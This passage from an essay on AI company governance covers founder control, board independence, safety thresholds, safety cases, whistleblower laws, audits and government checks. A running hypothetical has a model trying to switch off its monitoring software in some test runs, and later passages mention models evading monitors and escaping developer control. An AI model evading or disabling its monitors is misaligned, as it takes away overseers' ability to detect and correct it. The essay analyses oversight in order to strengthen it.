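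Shareholders can also change the trust itself. Under the 2023 rules, the trustees could change it with the agreement of either the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to choose most of the board, the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change it without the trustees. Anthropic called this a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, and the required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. Loops complained in October that the trust agreement was still secret, so outsiders could not check the details.

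Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 and had to threaten to leave. At Anthropic, a chief executive with loyal co-founders and staff could overrule the trust within the rules. This would protect the company from foolish trustees, but it would weaken the trust when a popular leader was wrong.

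### Founders who control the votes

Zuckerberg controls Meta more securely than Altman or Amodei controls his company. His special shares carry ten votes each, which gives him well over half of the votes. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them, so he can ignore them if they advise him to delay a model.

Musk's AI company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX, where he has long held most of the votes. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever refused to give him this kind of control over OpenAI because they feared creating a dictator. Nobody at xAI could refuse him that control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangement to Zuckerberg's and Musk's. But a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and its seven founders share their votes, so Dario Amodei needs at least three co-founders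 to agree with him.

Hassabis is in a different position because Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule or replace him. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Pichai could stop a release that Hassabis was rushing out of utopian hope. He could also order one that Hassabis thought unsafe, and the need to defend Google's search business may give him a reason to. Above them both are Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold about half of Alphabet's votes. According to Musk, Page once said it would be fine for AI to replace humanity.

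Founder control can sometimes help safety. A founder who can't be outvoted can delay a model for six weeks without worrying that impatient investors will replace him, and Anthropic defends its structure on these grounds. Such control also makes the leader's beliefs matter more, whether they make him careful or reckless. At a company with dispersed shareholders, an unusually careful or unusually reckless leader would come under pressure to behave like other leaders.

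### Should directors share the mission?

Companies that worry about protecting their mission want directors who believe in it, but such directors may also share the leader's mistakes. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told AP that there are "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley where people really think their work is for the good of humanity (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)).

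Suppose each of five directors has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong about 6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the board will be wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single director.

Directors who don't care about the mission could be just as uniform, because they may all defer to profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says the directors' duty to shareholders would have obliged them to accept an offer so far above their advisers' valuation, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse such an offer. But they also have wide discretion over what counts as a benefit to humanity, so a director who wants to approve a profitable release can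 usually justify it on those grounds.

The 2023 crisis is evidence that board members who share a leader's beliefs about what AI will do can still supervise him, because they need not share his opinion of himself. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism and took catastrophic risk seriously, and Sutskever had signed the same extinction statement as Altman. All three still voted to dismiss him.

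The messianic belief, that humanity needs this particular company or leader to win, is the more dangerous one for a director to share. A director who holds it will think almost any delay helps someone worse. Reuters reported that Anthropic's prospectus calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which comes close to this belief. The phrase may be partly salesmanship, since prospectuses have to justify unusual voting rights to investors, but directors who took it literally would find it very hard to overrule the founders.

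The best candidate for a board seat would therefore take the risk of catastrophe seriously, doubt that the company is indispensable, know enough about the technology to question a safety report, and be appointed by someone other than the chief executive. Kolter seems to come closest. Anthropic's trust has chosen people from outside Amodei's circle, including Narasimhan and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, who are less likely to have absorbed the AI industry's beliefs. Narasimhan's industry has to test its products before selling them, but he would still depend on Anthropic's staff to explain what an AI model's test results mean.

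## Outside checks and decision procedures

An AI company's directors can act only on what they know, and they learn most of it from people who report to the chief executive. Some checks address this by setting the rules for a decision before anyone knows the test results. Others let outsiders see the results directly.

A hypothetical case shows how much each check could do. A company has promised to delay any model that tries to switch off its monitoring software in more than 2% of test runs. Its newest model does so in 3 of 100 runs, and the chief executive wants to release it next week. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the test doesn't establish whether the model exceeds the 2% limit.

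Any of the three distortions could lead him to push ahead. If his estimate of the risk is biased, he will call the three runs a fluke. If he exaggerates the stakes, he may accept the result but believe that each week of delay leads to thousands of deaths. If he overrates himself, he will think that his company can handle a risky model and that a rival would handle it worse.

### Thresholds and who can change them

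A threshold reduces bias if the company sets it before testing, when nobody knows which answer the leader will want. It also limits the damage from inflated stakes, because a rule such as "delay above 2%" leaves out the lives a model might save. That is a drawback if the model would save many lives.

Thresholds in AI companies' safety policies have changed their decisions. OpenAI's policy slowed its work on Astra in 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Under a rule like this, a company takes the cautious option when the evidence is ambiguous. But both policies were voluntary, and the companies could change them.

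The chief executive in our example could also get around the threshold without changing it, by ordering another 100 runs and counting only the latest set. A model with a true rate of 3% has a 42% chance of passing any one set and an 80% chance of passing at least one of three, so the policy has to fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them.

He could also rewrite the policy. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But the company chooses its own thresholds and can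 change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

Our chief executive could therefore raise the limit from 2% to 5% on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change a month later. A court might decide that the old limit bound him until he published the new one, but the law doesn't clearly settle this. He would have to publish a summary of the risk assessment and its results by the day of release, so outsiders might notice the problem then.

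SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, so it works better against lying than against motivated reasoning. A leader who has talked himself into believing that a model is safe is acting in good faith, and a court might also find his view reasonable because there is so little agreement about AI risk.

Some safety policies include an exception that a leader who fears rivals could use. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly. It would also first have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that judgement would be made by the people the policy was supposed to constrain.

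A better rule, which California does not require, would apply any change only to models the company has not yet begun to test, and would require the consent of someone who doesn't answer to the chief executive. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have rewritten its scaling policy in 2026, but no leader could loosen a limit because a particular model had failed it.

### Safety cases, internal audit and dissent

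A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases from operators of offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) proposes a similar rule for AI, under which companies would have to give positive evidence of safety before training or deploying a model. In our example, the chief executive would have to show that the three bad runs weren't a warning, instead of the testers having to prove that they were. He would also know before the test that he would have to persuade someone, and in experiments accountability works best when people know about it in advance.

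A safety case is of little use if everyone involved already thinks the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case between 2001 and 2005 but missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that they had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the independent adviser had been too compliant. An AI safety case therefore needs reviewers who will look for faults and whose careers don't depend on the product.

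Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. An internal team and the outside evaluator METR reviewed the report, and METR agreed with its main conclusion. But Anthropic had already released the models, so the reviews tested the argument but no release depended on the result.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe an ideal AI company, whose leaders are not natural optimists and avoid wishful thinking about safety. This is a good aim, but few boards could achieve it. Confident people tend to get the top jobs, and an optimist can be sure that he is being realistic. Warning people about their own bias does little to reduce it.

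Their procedures are more useful because they could restrain an optimistic leader too. They write that decisions to train or deploy AI should not depend on "the whims of a company's CEO". A chief risk officer, a senior executive in charge of managing risk, would review these decisions, and an internal audit team would check the company's precautions and report directly to the board. In our example, the auditors could tell the board about all three sets of runs, even if the chief executive mentioned only the one that passed.

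Hendrycks and colleagues invent a story about how this can fail. A chief risk officer, hired only to satisfy regulators, warns that the next model could help hackers. The other executives disagree, and he reluctantly approves the model. When he later asks to delay a larger model, the chief executive replies, "That's what you said the last time, and it turned out to be fine." The officer resigns, but he stays quiet because of an agreement not to criticise the company. His replacement approves the larger model, and terrorists use it to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

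The story is fiction, so it can't show how often this happens, though NASA's managers also treated each safe return as evidence that the next launch would be safe. The story does show a weakness in the proposal, which lets the officer object but not stop anything. He would have more influence if he could delay a release by, say, 30 days unless the board overruled him in writing.

California's SB 53 has since dealt with part of the officer's problem. It bars AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can act on it, and from using contracts to silence such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Sophie Luskin welcomed the protection for internal reports and the duty to tell staff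 their rights, but found the law inadequate overall.

The Illinois General Assembly passed a similar law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in 2026. It requires a large developer to update an employee who complains anonymously every month and to share complaints with its officers and directors every quarter. The developer need not share a complaint with an officer whom the employee accuses, which matters when that officer is the chief executive. But a quarterly report may come too late for a model due out next week.

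Both laws protect only employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably wouldn't have qualified, though he might have had rights under general whistleblower laws. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that there is a "specific and substantial danger" or that the company has broken the law. Three bad runs might not be enough, but evidence that the company ignored its own published threshold probably would be.

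Staff may also be unsure whether SB 53 covers their employer. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that in January 2026 only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to have trained large enough models, and only OpenAI also met the revenue test. Other companies may have qualified without disclosing how much computing power they used.

### Evaluators and auditors

An outside evaluator usually gets a model shortly before release and learns only what its own tests reveal. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 would have lasting access, similar to an employee's. In our example, they might see the original result, the repeated tests and the messages about raising the limit. They could object, and publish their objection if their agreement with the company allowed it, but they couldn't stop the release.

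Evaluators who work inside several companies could also test a leader's belief that he is more careful than his rivals. They could find out whether a rival runs the same tests as his company, fixes the problems it finds and delays models that fail, though they couldn't verify that his AI carries a 10% risk of disaster and the rival's 30%. If the two companies' precautions are about equal, his argument for benevolent preemption is much weaker.

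Audits under SB 315 are a different kind of check because the state requires them. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company publishes and must assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff responsible for safety have real power.

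An auditor could discover that our chief executive had ignored his own threshold. But the audit checks whether a company obeyed the law and its own framework, not whether 2% was a sensible limit or the model is safe. Because the audit happens once a year, it would probably come after the release. The state could then fine the company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 18 hours of revenue for even the smallest company the law covers, and up to $3 million for each later one.

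Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Neither deadline would apply to our three runs, because both laws exclude deception during a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion makes sense because companies might otherwise avoid difficult tests, but it means regulators may first learn of the result from the company's own summary.

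### Governments

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the outside checks covered here. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through appointed experts, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to send officials a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, normally by the time they release the model.

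European officials might therefore see the ambiguous result and act on it. But a company doesn't need their approval to release a model, and a company that withdrew a model from Europe could still sell it elsewhere or use it to build its next one.

In the United States, the federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page long. Each company promised to monitor its models, give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee these measures.

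The committee would receive reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator, so in our example the directors wouldn't have to rely on the chief executive's account. The committee is also supposed to ensure that the company fixes any problems, but the accord doesn't mention a power to block a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories' view that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

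The table shows the status of each check in December 2026. "None known" means there is no publicly known case in which the check stopped or changed a decision.

| Check | Distortion it could catch | Status | Could it stop the release? | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set in advance | Biased risk estimate, inflated stakes | Company promise; California can fine breaches | Yes, unless the leader can rewrite it | Slowed Astra; tightened safeguards on Claude Opus 4 |
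| Independently reviewed safety case | Biased risk estimate | Mostly a proposal | Only if release requires approval | None known |
| Risk officer and internal audit | Biased risk estimate, self-trust | Proposal; the accord promises an internal team | Only with a veto | None known |
| Whistleblower channels | Biased risk estimate, self-trust | Law in California and Illinois | No | None known |
| Embedded evaluators | Biased risk estimate, self-trust | Company promise | No | None known |
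| Illinois audits | Self-trust, if it led him to break the rules | Law, from 2028 | No | Not yet begun |
| EU powers | Biased risk estimate | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | In Europe, usually after release | None known |
| White House accord | Biased risk estimate, self-trust | Company promise | Not explicitly | None known |

At OpenAI, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could also halt the release. At most other companies, the chief executive would still decide unless the board intervened.

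Only the threshold does much to counter inflated stakes, because almost every other check measures a model's danger and not the benefit the leader expects from it. A leader who thinks a delay will lead to a million deaths can accept all the evaluators' findings and still release the model. A company could require him to write down that estimate and have someone with no stake in the release check it, including how many of those people a rival's model would save anyway. None of the laws or promises described here requires this.

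### Who pays the auditor

A company that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked "Who audits the AI auditors?" when writing about a "giant loophole" in the White House accord. The question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors.

Illinois bans auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bans audit fees that depend on the result. But a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, which gives an auditor who wants to keep a valuable client a reason to avoid displeasing it.

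California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. Under the first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for approving independent verification organisations, which would assess AI risks. Developers don't have to use one, but a court can consider an audit as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI. The second, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires auditors who check compliance with state AI rules to register from 2029, and lets people report auditors' misconduct. It also bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit.

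Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a stronger remedy in an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

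Smoke is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so the effect might be smaller at AI companies. But a second team could rerun a test or confirm how many times the company ran it. Neither Illinois nor California assigns auditors at random, although random assignment would remove the auditor's main reason to please the company.

### Secrecy and delay

Outsiders may learn little from the audits. An Illinois company can make its auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking. The company publishes a redacted report and sends the state a redacted copy. The unredacted report is exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

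The companies have a good reason for some of this secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model evades its monitors could help an attacker. The law requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. But nobody needs to know how a model evades its monitors to judge whether a leader bent the rules. A company could publish how many times it repeated each test and whether it changed a threshold afterwards without helping attackers.

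The law also moves slowly compared with AI. Illinois lawmakers delayed the start of SB 315 from 2027 to 2028, The X Radio reported. California's auditor registry is due in 2029. If Amodei's guess about when powerful AI might arrive was roughly right, some of the most important decisions will come before the first audit.

A law passed quickly could be worse if it locked in the wrong tests. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge stopped being informative within a few years, so a law requiring them would now be of little use. California and Illinois avoided that problem by letting companies choose and update their own thresholds, but this also lets a company's leader weaken them. Lawmakers could keep that flexibility and still require companies to give notice before a change takes effect, as is often required for changes to a contract.

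### Officials with their own hopes for AI

Officials may want AI to succeed as much as the leaders they supervise. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, to capture the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", Crowell & Moring reported. Days later he created a federal task force whose purposes include keeping America ahead. An official who believes that falling behind China would be a catastrophe could make the company leaders' argument for benevolent preemption on behalf of his country.

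Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that regulators have independent staff and not depend on a single source of expertise, such as large companies. That would help regulators make technical judgements, but it wouldn't remove political pressure from above.

Having several checks whose members want different things should also help. SB 813 requires the state agency to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies in the groups that advise it on standards. The engineers have a commercial reason to point out that a rival's test is too easy, and the safety experts can object if all the companies prefer an easy one. European officials may also be less worried than American ones about slowing down an American company, though they have hopes for their own industry. These differences protect the public only if the people involved can see the original results. If they all rely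 on the chief executive's summary of our three bad runs, they may all make his mistake.
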